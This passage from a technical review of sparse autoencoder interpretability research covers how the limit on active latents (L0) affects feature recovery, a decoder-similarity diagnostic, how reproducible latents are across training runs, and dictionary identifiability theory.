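| 5 | Every feature correctly |
| 6 | Slightly wrong latents, with no consistent pattern |
| 8 | Mostly wrong latents, with no consistent pattern |

In the 50-feature test, an L0 of 18 also produced some mixed latents, but many others were still correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that a limit that is too low may be worse than one that is too high. The table shows that a high limit can also do serious damage. The limit of 8 in the table exceeds the true value by about the same proportion as 18 exceeds the true value of 11 in the 50-feature test.

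### Changing the limit during training

If the limit changes during training, it matters whether it starts too high or too low. Using the 50-feature data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso moved L0 steadily to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 steps, then trained for another 5,000. The autoencoder ended with the correct features when L0 started at 20, but many latents were still wrong when it started at 2.

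The researchers' explanation is that a low limit pulls the latents into a local minimum that is hard to leave once the limit rises. A high limit has no comparable pull towards any particular wrong dictionary. However, training at the correct limit lasted only 5,000 steps, and the researchers do not report whether longer training would have repaired the latents.

This is a reason to start with many active latents and then reduce the number, as Makhzani and Frey did to prevent dead units. It also suggests training a new autoencoder instead of raising the limit on one that was trained with a low limit.

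The forum post also tried using two limits at once, by adding the reconstruction errors for a low and a high limit:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{k=4} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{k=8} .$$

The 20-feature autoencoder still mixed $f_0$ into other latents with $\lambda = 1$, but it recovered every feature with $\lambda = 20$, even though neither limit on active latents was correct. The high limit reduces the incentive to mix correlated features, while the low limit rules out dictionaries that work only with extra latents. The right $\lambda$ may depend on the data, and for a language model there is no list of true features to check the result against.

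### Why reconstruction plots can mislead

Papers that introduce a new type of autoencoder usually plot reconstruction error against L0. Researchers consider one design better than another if it has lower error at the same L0. When they compare designs this way, they treat the choice of L0 as a matter of preference between fewer active latents and a more accurate reconstruction.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drew such a plot for the 50-feature data, with one curve for trained autoencoders and one for the correct dictionary. The correct dictionary had the higher error at every L0 below 11, so a training method that found the true features would look like a failure on this plot. Their companion post, *The Sparsity vs Reconstruction Tradeoff Illusion*, shows the extreme case of an L0 of 1, where the trained latents had almost no relation to the true features but reconstructed the data much better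 than the correct dictionary did.

The ranking reverses only when L0 is too low. At an L0 of 11, the trained dictionary and the correct one were the same. But a plot of this kind doesn't show the true L0, so a reader can't tell which part to trust. Comparing selection rules by reconstruction at equal L0, as most of the 2024 papers did, therefore doesn't establish which rule finds the right features.

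*SynthSAEBench* reports a case where better reconstruction goes with worse features for another reason. It varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed, so the features overlapped more in the smaller spaces, and it trained every autoencoder with an L0 of 25. Most types of autoencoder explained less of the variance as overlap increased. MP-SAE, which is based on matching pursuit, explained more of it as overlap increased, but its latents matched the true features less well.

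The researchers conclude that MP-SAE's stronger encoder reduces the error by exploiting accidental overlaps between features. MP-SAE did recover hierarchical features exactly in the test by Costa and colleagues, but the features in that test were not forced to overlap in this way.

### Detecting mixing from the dictionary alone

If reconstruction error cannot identify the right L0, researchers need another measure. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average similarity between decoder vectors:

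$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big| ,$$

where $h$ is the number of latents and $d_i$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$. The reasoning is that latents which include parts of the same feature point in more similar directions.

Suppose the true features are perpendicular and each decoder vector includes a share $\gamma_i$ of one common feature $g$:

$$d_i = \sqrt{1 - \gamma_i^2}\, f_i + \gamma_i\, g .$$

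The cosine similarity between two such vectors is $\gamma_i \gamma_j$. If both shares are 0.3, the similarity is 0.09, compared with zero for the correct vectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to prove that $c_{\text{dec}}$ rises whenever at least two latents include some of $g$. Too high a limit can also raise $c_{\text{dec}}$. In the example with two features and a limit of two, the incorrect vectors $l_1$ and $l_2$ have an absolute similarity of 0.8.

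On the 50-feature data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders. The minimum stayed near the true L0 when the researchers represented the features in only 40 dimensions, which forced them to overlap.

In autoencoders with only 25 latents, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest when L0 was near 7.6, the combined L0 of the 25 most frequent features. A narrower dictionary should therefore have a lower limit on active latents. Even at the best limit, the 25-latent autoencoders mixed in features that had no latent of their own.

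A low $c_{\text{dec}}$ is only indirect evidence of correct features. The proof assumes that the true features are perpendicular, but related concepts in a language model may have similar directions. A dictionary that captured those directions faithfully would have a higher $c_{\text{dec}}$ than one that did not. Absorption also raises $c_{\text{dec}}$, because an absorbed vector has a similarity of 0.71 with the broad feature's vector.

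Near-duplicate latents raise it too. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) searched several types of autoencoder for pairs of latents that have similar decoder vectors but dissimilar encoder rows, and that activate on almost none of the same inputs. Such a pair may divide one feature's inputs between two latents. The search found at least one pair in 56% of the autoencoders with an L0 below 50 and in 43% of those with an L0 between 50 and 200, so keeping L0 low does not prevent this kind of duplication.

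### Results on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens. They varied the limit on active latents, with three runs per limit. They then compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a simple classifier can detect a labelled concept from a few latents.

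On Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum, much as in the synthetic data. On Gemma, it was high at low L0 but nearly flat over a long range above that, with its minimum somewhere in that range. Both curves had an elbow at an L0 of about 200, below which $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply. Sparse probing also worked best near this L0 on both models.

The agreement between the two measures is the best evidence that the synthetic results apply to language models, because the measures rely on different information. $c_{\text{dec}}$ compares decoder vectors without using labels, while probing relies on labels. In his audit of SAEBench, Chanin found that the most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets. When he repeated it five times on one autoencoder, using five latents per concept, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.002.

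Sparse probing can probably show that an L0 of 10 is much too low, but it may not distinguish 200 from 250. When Chanin used probes with 16 latents per concept to compare four similar variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder, a different variant scored best in each of three training runs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out bad values, especially low ones. They think it is most useful in fields such as biology and chemistry, where a model may have no labelled concepts to probe for.

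They also found that most of the publicly available autoencoders they examined had an L0 below 100. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimate that the right L0 is about 200 to 250. If they are right, many latents that researchers have studied in that model contain parts of correlated features. The estimate does not transfer directly to other autoencoders, because the right L0 depends on the model, layer, training text and width.

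### BatchTopK and JumpReLU at high L0

The researchers also compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, training each autoencoder on a billion tokens. At low L0, both had high $c_{\text{dec}}$ and poor probing results. BatchTopK's $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest near an L0 of 200 and then rose considerably, while JumpReLU's was lowest at about 250 to 300 and rose much less. JumpReLU also did much better at sparse probing at high L0.

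Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU benefits from having a separate threshold for each latent, because a single limit could be too high for some latents and too low for others. To look for this, they measured how strongly training inputs project onto the decoder vectors of BatchTopK autoencoders. If a vector mixes many features, most inputs should project onto it positively or negatively, which widens the distribution of projections around zero. The distribution was wide at an L0 of 10 and at 2,000, and narrow at 200. At 750, its centre was even narrower, but it also had a large group of strong projections. They interpret this as a sign that some latents had become cleaner and others more mixed.

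As L0 rose, BatchTopK's shared threshold fell, as expected, since a lower threshold lets more latents pass. JumpReLU's average threshold rose, however, and its thresholds varied more between latents. Encoder biases also increased with L0, so the higher thresholds may have partly offset them.

But the comparison cannot show that separate thresholds caused the difference. BatchTopK can also adjust individual latents to some extent through their encoder biases, which varied much more between latents than JumpReLU's did. The two methods also used different losses and learning rates, and in this version of JumpReLU the threshold's gradient affects the other weights.

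JumpReLU had another advantage on the 50-feature data. Its L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalty weights, so the researchers did not have to know the right value in advance. This was probably easier because every feature had a typical strength of about 1, so a moderate penalty could remove false activations without silencing real ones. In a language model, feature strengths may vary continuously from strong to very weak. L0 would then change steadily with the penalty, and there might be no single number of features that are "present".

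*SynthSAEBench* tested the two methods over a narrower range of L0, from 15 to 45. They detected true features with nearly the same accuracy when L0 was 20 or 25, and had similar reconstruction error. This agrees with the Gemma results, where large differences appeared only at high L0.

### Choosing the limit in practice

Finding the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ requires training a series of autoencoders. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 during a single run. Every 100 steps, their method estimates whether the last change in L0 raised or lowered $c_{\text{dec}}$ and moves L0 accordingly, with a slight preference for lower values. It starts from a high L0 because falling too low, even briefly, could do lasting damage. This worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. Near the best L0, $c_{\text{dec}}$ varies little with L0 and takes many steps to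 respond to a change, so the method easily overshoots.

Another approach, approximate feature activation (AFA), chooses the number of latents separately for each input. It assumes that the true features are nearly perpendicular and adds latents until the length of the code is close to the length of the activation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that this tends to produce a much higher L0 than most researchers consider practical. In *ClasSAE* (2026), an autoencoder of this type settled at about 1,184 active latents, while the others had a target of about 380. It explained 99.1% of the variance, only slightly more than the 98.6% explained by JumpReLU, the best of the others.

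*SynthSAEBench* provides further evidence about the right limit, using data with a true L0 of 34. As L0 rose, latents fired on more of the inputs that contained their feature, but also on more inputs that did not. The researchers chose an L0 of 25 for their later tests because it suited most types of autoencoder. A value below 34 makes sense because the dictionaries had far fewer latents than the data had features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also wrote this paper, so it is not an independent replication, although its data are larger and include hierarchies.

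Some applications appear less sensitive to the limit. *Less is Enough* (2026) used a TopK autoencoder with 65,536 latents on Llama 3.1 8B to help generate varied training data, and found that results changed little for $k$ between 10 and 40. That range is too narrow to test the claim about low limits, because if the right value for this model is near 200, every setting tested was too low.

The best limit can also depend on what the user wants to measure. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) used latents to adjust estimates of causal effects for differences between texts. With 128 latents and $k$ set to 8, 16, 32 or 64, smaller values of $k$ generally gave a lower average error, while larger values gave better coverage, meaning that the stated uncertainty ranges contained the true effect more often.

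## How many latents reappear when training is repeated

Training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed, so two runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries. Comparing the runs is a way to check a dictionary without labelled concepts. A direction that appears in many runs probably reflects something in the activations, whereas one that appears only once may be an accident of that run.

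### Deciding whether two latents are the same

Latents have no natural order, so latent 5 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Researchers therefore compare the latents' directions, usually by the cosine similarity between decoder vectors. They then pair the latents in one of two ways. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in run A with the most similar latent in run B, and several latents in A may share a partner. One-to-one matching uses each latent once and maximises the total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently.

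Suppose each run has two latents, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2, so both have a match at a threshold of 0.7. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because their total similarity is 1.15, compared with 1.10 for the alternative pairing. A2 then counts as unmatched, because its similarity to B2 is only 0.20.

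In trained autoencoders, the two methods give nearly the same result. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that 97.8% of the latents matched by at least one method were matched by both. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also found little difference between the methods.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) also used the usual threshold of 0.7 to compare dictionaries of different widths on GPT-2 small in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They added latents from a wider autoencoder to a narrower one, one at a time. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the narrower dictionary tended to reduce the reconstruction error, while more similar ones tended to increase it because they duplicated existing latents. The same researchers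 used a threshold of 0.4 for Gemma Scope, so 0.7 is not universal.

A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) rotated one of two dictionaries at random, and no pair of latents reached that similarity. In the unrotated dictionaries, stable latents and their matches also fired on mostly the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match.

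But 0.7 is a loose threshold for matching directions. The vectors can be about 46 degrees apart, in which case each accounts for only about half of the other's squared length. Even the faithful and absorbed dictionaries from the earlier example would count as equivalent. Both contain $f_1$, and the faithful $f_2$ has a similarity of 0.71 with the absorbed $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The encoder rows would match too, since $f_1$ and $f_1 - f_2$ also have a similarity of 0.71. Two runs can therefore match by this measure even if the broad latent fails to activate on some inputs in only one of them.

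### Different ways to report agreement

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three numbers for each pair of runs. The first is the average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in the other run. The second is the share of latents for which this similarity is above 0.7. The third is the share that also pass a stricter test, introduced by Paulo and Belrose. A latent passes if one-to-one matching matches it to the same partner by encoder rows and by decoder vectors, with both similarities above 0.7.

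Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, average the similarities after one-to-one matching:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\cos(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)})\big| ,$$

where $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are the decoder vectors of the two runs, $n$ is the number of latents and $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing. The small example has a PW-MCC of 0.575. The share of latents in run A with a match is 50% under one-to-one matching and 100% under nearest-neighbour matching. A PW-MCC of 0.80 therefore does not mean that 80% of latents reappeared.

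Song and colleagues checked whether similar vectors also have similar meanings. They had a language model explain both latents in each pair, then rate from 1 to 10 how similar the explanations were. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, compared with 1.7 for pairs below 0.11.

### Two runs and nine runs

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. Each run used 8 billion tokens. By their strict test, two runs shared only 42% of their latents. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

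They then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35% of a run's latents had no match in any of the other eight runs. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levelled off above zero fitted the results much better than one that kept falling towards zero.

If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. The actual figure is 35%, so latents differ greatly in how reliably they return, which the average for two runs does not show.

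Paulo and Belrose call unmatched latents "orphans." To see whether orphans were meaningful, they tested how well an automatically written explanation of each latent predicted where it fired. Latents found in more runs had higher average scores, but many orphans also scored well. One orphan fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of about 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer, often non-English words. A single run can therefore miss interpretable directions that another run finds.

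### Why the 2024 results looked better

According to Paulo and Belrose, two earlier studies found that more than 90% of latents were shared between runs on GPT-2. The studies were an anonymous draft of the paper by Leask and colleagues, and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* by Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024). Paulo and Belrose point out that these studies used ReLU autoencoders instead of TopK, and fewer latents.

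Width explains little of the difference in the second case. Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 latents, and about 26,000 were still alive in the layer-6 autoencoder they analysed most closely, not many fewer than the 32,768 used on Pythia-160M. They also compared runs by nearest-neighbour similarity of the decoder vectors, which is easier to pass than the strict test. The L1 penalty is a more likely cause, because Paulo and Belrose found more overlap on GPT-2 for ReLU and Gated autoencoders trained with L1 than for TopK ones.

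The reconstruction term also affects how many latents reappear. Braun and colleagues trained some ReLU autoencoders to preserve GPT-2's output instead of reconstructing the activation, while keeping the L1 penalty. Two such runs learned quite different latents. When they added a loss for errors in the activations of later layers, the runs again learned similar latents. Many dictionaries can apparently lead to the same output, and requiring them to match activations narrows the choice.

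### Reappearance over 96 runs

With enough runs, researchers can estimate how reliably each latent returns. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, $k = 64$ and a billion training tokens. They chose one run as the anchor and compared its latents with the other $N = 95$ runs. The estimated *reappearance probability* of latent $i$ is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{r=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j\, \cos\big(d_i,\, d_j^{(r)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big] ,$$

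where $d_j^{(r)}$ is the $j$-th decoder vector of run $r$, and the bracket counts as 1 when the condition holds. In words, it is the share of the other runs that contain a sufficiently similar decoder vector.

The paper calls a latent *stable* if its reappearance probability is at least 95% and *unstable* if it is at most 5%. With 95 comparisons, a stable latent must reappear in at least 91 runs and an unstable one in no more than four. 52.2% of latents were stable and 9.8% were unstable. The other 38% were in neither group, although the paper says relatively few latents lie in the middle.

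The average reappearance probability was about 75%. This can be compared with the 42% from Pythia-160M because both measure the typical overlap between two runs. The GPT-2 dictionaries were half as wide, came from a different part of the network, and only had to match on their decoder vectors. Any of these differences could have raised the figure.

The number of runs also affects what counts as stable. Lim and colleagues mostly compared each latent with two other runs and called it stable if it appeared in both. A latent with a reappearance probability of 80% would pass that test 64% of the time, even though it is well below the 95% cutoff. The percentage of latents counted as stable therefore tends to be higher with a few runs than with 96.

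### Stability under different selection rules

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared several types of autoencoder on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

| Type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
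| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

At an L0 of about 60, the ReLU autoencoder had almost no unstable latents but explained the least variance. TopK and BatchTopK gave nearly identical results, and JumpReLU fell between them and ReLU. Gerasimov and colleagues see a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. They suspect that the main source of instability is the fixed limit on active latents, whether it applies to each input or to a whole batch.

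The trade-off doesn't account for all of the differences. JumpReLU at an L0 of 93 and TopK at 80 explained the same share of the variance, but TopK had three times as many unstable latents. ReLU at 91 and TopK at 32 also explained similar shares, and the ReLU autoencoder was much more stable, though it used almost three times as many active latents.

Song and colleagues found a different ranking on Pythia-160M. Of the seven types they trained, TopK and BatchTopK had the highest PW-MCC, with TopK at about 0.80. Standard ReLU autoencoders scored lower, partly because many of their latents fired very rarely and had poor matches in other runs. For each type, the researchers selected the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so each result is a best case. The ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 had hardly any unmatched latents, so the ranking may depend on how well the training recipe keeps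 rare latents alive.

### More active latents, less agreement

In TopK autoencoders, increasing $k$ improved reconstruction but made the latents less stable. On GPT-2, the share of unstable latents more than doubled as $k$ rose from 32 to 80. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap between training runs at larger $k$.

Lim and colleagues tested larger values on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. They trained three autoencoders for each $k$, with 8,192 latents and a billion tokens:

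| $k$ | Stable, all latents | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 0.17% |
| 128 | 55.7% | 1.4% |
| 256 | 3.4% | 69.3% |

At $k = 256$, most latents had died, and a dead latent is unlikely to match anything. The researchers argue that this does not explain the collapse, because only about 16% of the latents that still fired were stable. Adjusting the similarity threshold for each $k$ did not eliminate the gap either.

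But leaving dead latents out of the count doesn't undo their effect on training. Only about 2,500 latents survived, less than a third of the dictionary, and about a tenth of them were active on each token. These runs therefore differed from the others in effective width as well as in $k$. The latents died even though the runs used both remedies that Gao and colleagues recommend. Runs at $k = 256$ with few dead latents would give a fairer test.

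A limit of 256 is also very high for activations with 512 dimensions. With so many latents available for each input, many different dictionaries may reconstruct the activations about equally well.

The decline in agreement conflicts with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that sparse probing works best near an L0 of 200. The best TopK setting on GPT-2 for agreement between runs was 32, the smallest that Gerasimov and colleagues tried.

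The synthetic tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest how both results could be true. The errors followed a consistent pattern only when $k$ was too low, so runs with a low $k$ could learn the same wrong directions. Raising $k$ could then make latents better at detecting concepts while making runs less alike. This is only a possible explanation, since the probing and stability results come from different models and values of $k$.

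Song and colleagues expect agreement between runs to fall when $k$ is too small or too large, and propose choosing the $k$ at which agreement peaks. The GPT-2 results show no such peak between 32 and 80. If a low $k$ does make runs agree on mixed latents, agreement could also peak below the $k$ that gives the best features.

The conflict may be milder for JumpReLU. On GPT-2, the share of its latents that reappeared when training was repeated barely changed between an L0 of 29 and 93. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that JumpReLU lost less probing performance than BatchTopK at high L0.

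### Wider dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries overlapped less on Pythia-160M. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues are less consistent. They trained TopK autoencoders of different widths on three layers of each of three models:

| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
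| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 8.8% | 33.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 8.0% | 5.1% | 44.7% | 43.2% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 13.6% | 4.9% | 42.1% | 63.4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 31.6% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 6.4% | 11.4% | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 65.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
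| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 68.1% | 50.9% |

The stable share was lower at the larger width in seven of the nine cases, sometimes only slightly. The unstable share rose in five cases and fell in four. Widening a dictionary may make some stable latents reappear only occasionally, without creating many that almost never reappear. The unstable share's jump to 46.8% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M is an outlier and could reflect poorly trained runs.

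The row for layer 7 of GPT-2 lists 8.0% of latents as unstable and 44.7% as stable, whereas the comparison of selection rules gives 9.8% and 52.2% for what appears to be the same setting. Differences of a few percentage points between conditions may therefore not mean much.

Song and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on synthetic data, where the number of true features is known. With 16 latents for 16 features, the latents matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, and agreement between runs was about as high. With 160 latents for 80 features, similarity to the true features was still 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. Two runs can therefore differ even when each has found the true features, because each may use its spare latents differently. With 80 latents for 800 features, similarity to the true features fell to 0.75 and agreement between runs to 0.60.

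### Longer training

Longer training makes runs more alike, up to a point. In the Pythia-70M autoencoders of Lim and colleagues, stability at $k = 64$ and $k = 128$ rose along an S-shaped curve during training. Excluding latents that fired too rarely or matched in only one of the two other runs, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Comparing briefly trained autoencoders would therefore greatly overstate the effect of the seed.

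Gerasimov and colleagues varied training on GPT-2 from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents had fallen to between 8% and 10% after a billion tokens and then levelled off near 8%, so ten times more data made little difference. The share of stable latents was still rising at 10 billion tokens, though more slowly. More training apparently helps latents that already return in many runs, but a small group still almost never returns.

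### A network that has learned nothing

High agreement could come from the autoencoder's training procedure or the language model's architecture, regardless of what the model had learned. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same settings as for the trained model. The trained model had a large group of stable latents over a wide range of similarity thresholds. In the random model, the stable share was much smaller and most latents were unstable.

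Automatic explanations separated the two models less clearly, because many latents from the random network also had explanations that predicted well where they fired. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the language model has learned, so it is useful to also check whether the latent reappears when training is repeated.

This control rules out one misleading cause of high agreement, but several others remain. For example, training on a real model can produce the same blend of correlated features in every run, and that blend would count as stable.

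### Runs that see the same data in the same order

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each used the same activations in the same order for every run, so only the starting weights differed. This isolates the effect of the seed, but someone repeating the training independently will usually shuffle the data differently too.

Lim and colleagues say that a shared order probably makes runs easier to match. This is plausible for TopK because the first batches help determine which latents gain an early advantage. If they are right, the 42%, 52% and 64% reported above all overestimate what a fully independent repetition would find. None of the three studies measured the size of this effect.

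The ReLU autoencoders of Braun and colleagues are a partial exception, because their seed changed both the data samples and the starting weights. The runs still learned similar latents, so at least under an L1 penalty, agreement does not depend on seeing the data in the same order.

Starting autoencoders from the same weights can also inflate agreement between them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Balagansky and colleagues had matched latents between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably helped them do so.

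## Why some latents reappear and others do not

Two runs on the same activations can learn different latents because several dictionaries fit those activations about equally well, or because training stopped before it reached the best dictionary. Research on sparse coding has established conditions under which a dictionary is *identifiable*, meaning that it is the only one that fits, apart from changes of order and scale. Those changes don't affect the reconstruction as long as the latents' values adjust to match.

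### When only one answer fits

With a known dictionary $D$, only the code is in question. A classical condition by Donoho and Elad uses the dictionary's *spark*, the smallest number of its vectors that are linearly dependent:

$$\operatorname{spark}(D) = \min\{\, \|z\|_0 : Dz = 0,\; z \neq 0 \,\},$$

where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries. If the spark is greater than $2m$, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) summarises the result, an activation has at most one exact code with $m$ or fewer active latents. The proof is short. If two such codes gave the same activation, their difference would have at most $2m$ nonzero entries, and $D$ would map it to zero. The condition rules that out.

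Three vectors in a plane have a spark of 3 if no two are parallel, so the guarantee covers only inputs with one active latent. This is why the earlier example with three decoder vectors had more than one exact solution. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the spark could be as high as 769, which would extend the guarantee to inputs with up to 384 active latents. But if any three latents in the dictionary lie in a common plane, the spark is at most 3.

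When the condition fails, fixing the dictionary does not guarantee that encoders will select the same latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, two continuous encoders can select different latents for the same input while each activating at most $k$ latents.

If the dictionary is also unknown, the inputs must contain enough different combinations of features. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that for $n$ features with $k$ active at once,

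$$N = k \binom{n}{k}^2$$

suitably chosen inputs determine any dictionary that meets the spark condition. For 100 features with eight active, this is about $3 \times 10^{23}$ inputs. Fewer may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Song and colleagues likewise list two requirements, a suitable dictionary and sufficiently varied codes. The codes in the earlier absorption example were not varied enough, because $f_2$ never occurred without $f_1$. The faithful and absorbed dictionaries both consist of independent vectors, so the codes are unique under either one, but we cannot tell from the data which dictionary is right.

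*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) derives the spark-based result from a more general theory and notes that work on sparse autoencoders doesn't usually take this perspective. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* cites a related guarantee for TopK autoencoders, but the guarantee requires zero reconstruction error. The TopK autoencoders trained on GPT-2 with $k = 64$ don't meet this condition, since they explained only 89% of the variance.

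### Recovery of extremely rare features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, include the encoder in their analysis. Their autoencoder uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, and has no biases or L1 penalty. They assume that:

- the activation is an exact weighted sum of $n$ feature directions;
- each feature is zero with probability $S$, independently of the others, and $S$ approaches 1;
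- no two feature directions have a positive dot product;
- the autoencoder has at least $n$ latents.

Their recovery theorem shows that using the true directions as encoder rows then minimises the reconstruction error. With exactly $n$ latents, this is the only minimum, apart from the order of the latents (the uniqueness theorem).

The recovery theorem holds because, as $S$ approaches 1, almost every nonempty input contains a single feature. That feature's latent gets the right value, and all other latents get zero or a negative number, which ReLU sets to zero.

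When an input contains several features, the latents' values may not match the features' strengths. For example, if three feature directions are 120 degrees apart and the features have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the corresponding latents have values of 0.3, 0 and 0. In synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, Cui and colleagues found that each latent responded to fewer features on average as the features became sparser, as the theory predicts.

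The condition on dot products is restrictive because a space of $M$ dimensions can hold at most $2M$ directions without a positive dot product between any two, or 1,536 in GPT-2. The autoencoders compared on that model had 16,384 latents. Cui and colleagues say that recovery is also possible with some positive overlap under TopK or JumpReLU.

The uniqueness theorem has a more serious problem. Its published proof works through only two perpendicular features and then extends the conclusion to every case. Three directions $g_1, g_2, g_3$ at 120 degrees are a counterexample. They add up to zero, and the encoder rows can be $-\sqrt{2}\,g_1$, $-\sqrt{2}\,g_2$ and $-\sqrt{2}\,g_3$. On the input $g_1$, latent 1 is silent and the other two have the value $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the reconstruction is

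$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(-\sqrt{2}\,g_2 - \sqrt{2}\,g_3\big) = -(g_2 + g_3) = g_1 .$$

The same holds for $g_2$ and $g_3$. This autoencoder reconstructs every single-feature input perfectly, although each of its latents fires for two features.

Including inputs with two features would favour the true directions, whose squared error on $g_1 + g_2$ is 0.25, compared with 1 for the alternative. The proof omits these inputs because they become vanishingly rare as $S$ approaches 1.

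Pressure for sparsity also favours the true directions, which need one active latent per feature instead of two. An L1 penalty applies this pressure on every input, while TopK applies it only when an input needs more than $k$ latents. This may be one reason L1 autoencoders had few unstable latents on GPT-2, and a larger $k$ made TopK latents less stable.

### How runs get stuck in different places

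Even if one dictionary is best, training may not find it, because the loss is not convex. With two perpendicular features and two latents, assigning the latents to $f_1$ and $f_2$ gives an exact reconstruction, and so does swapping them. Halfway between these two sets of weights, both latents point between the features and the reconstruction is worse, so the loss is higher there than at either minimum, which is impossible for a convex loss.

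*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* shows that an approximate version of the loss, which considers only inputs with one feature, is convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed. It is also convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed, as long as each latent keeps responding to the same features. Training both together can still lead to a poor solution.

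The paper's example has two perpendicular features and two latents, only one of which may fire per input. Latent 1 fires for both features and latent 2 is dead. Suppose that latent 1's encoder row and decoder column are both $\cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$. Its squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ on $f_1$ and $\cos^2\theta$ on $f_2$, so the total is

$$\sin^2\theta + \cos^2\theta = 1$$

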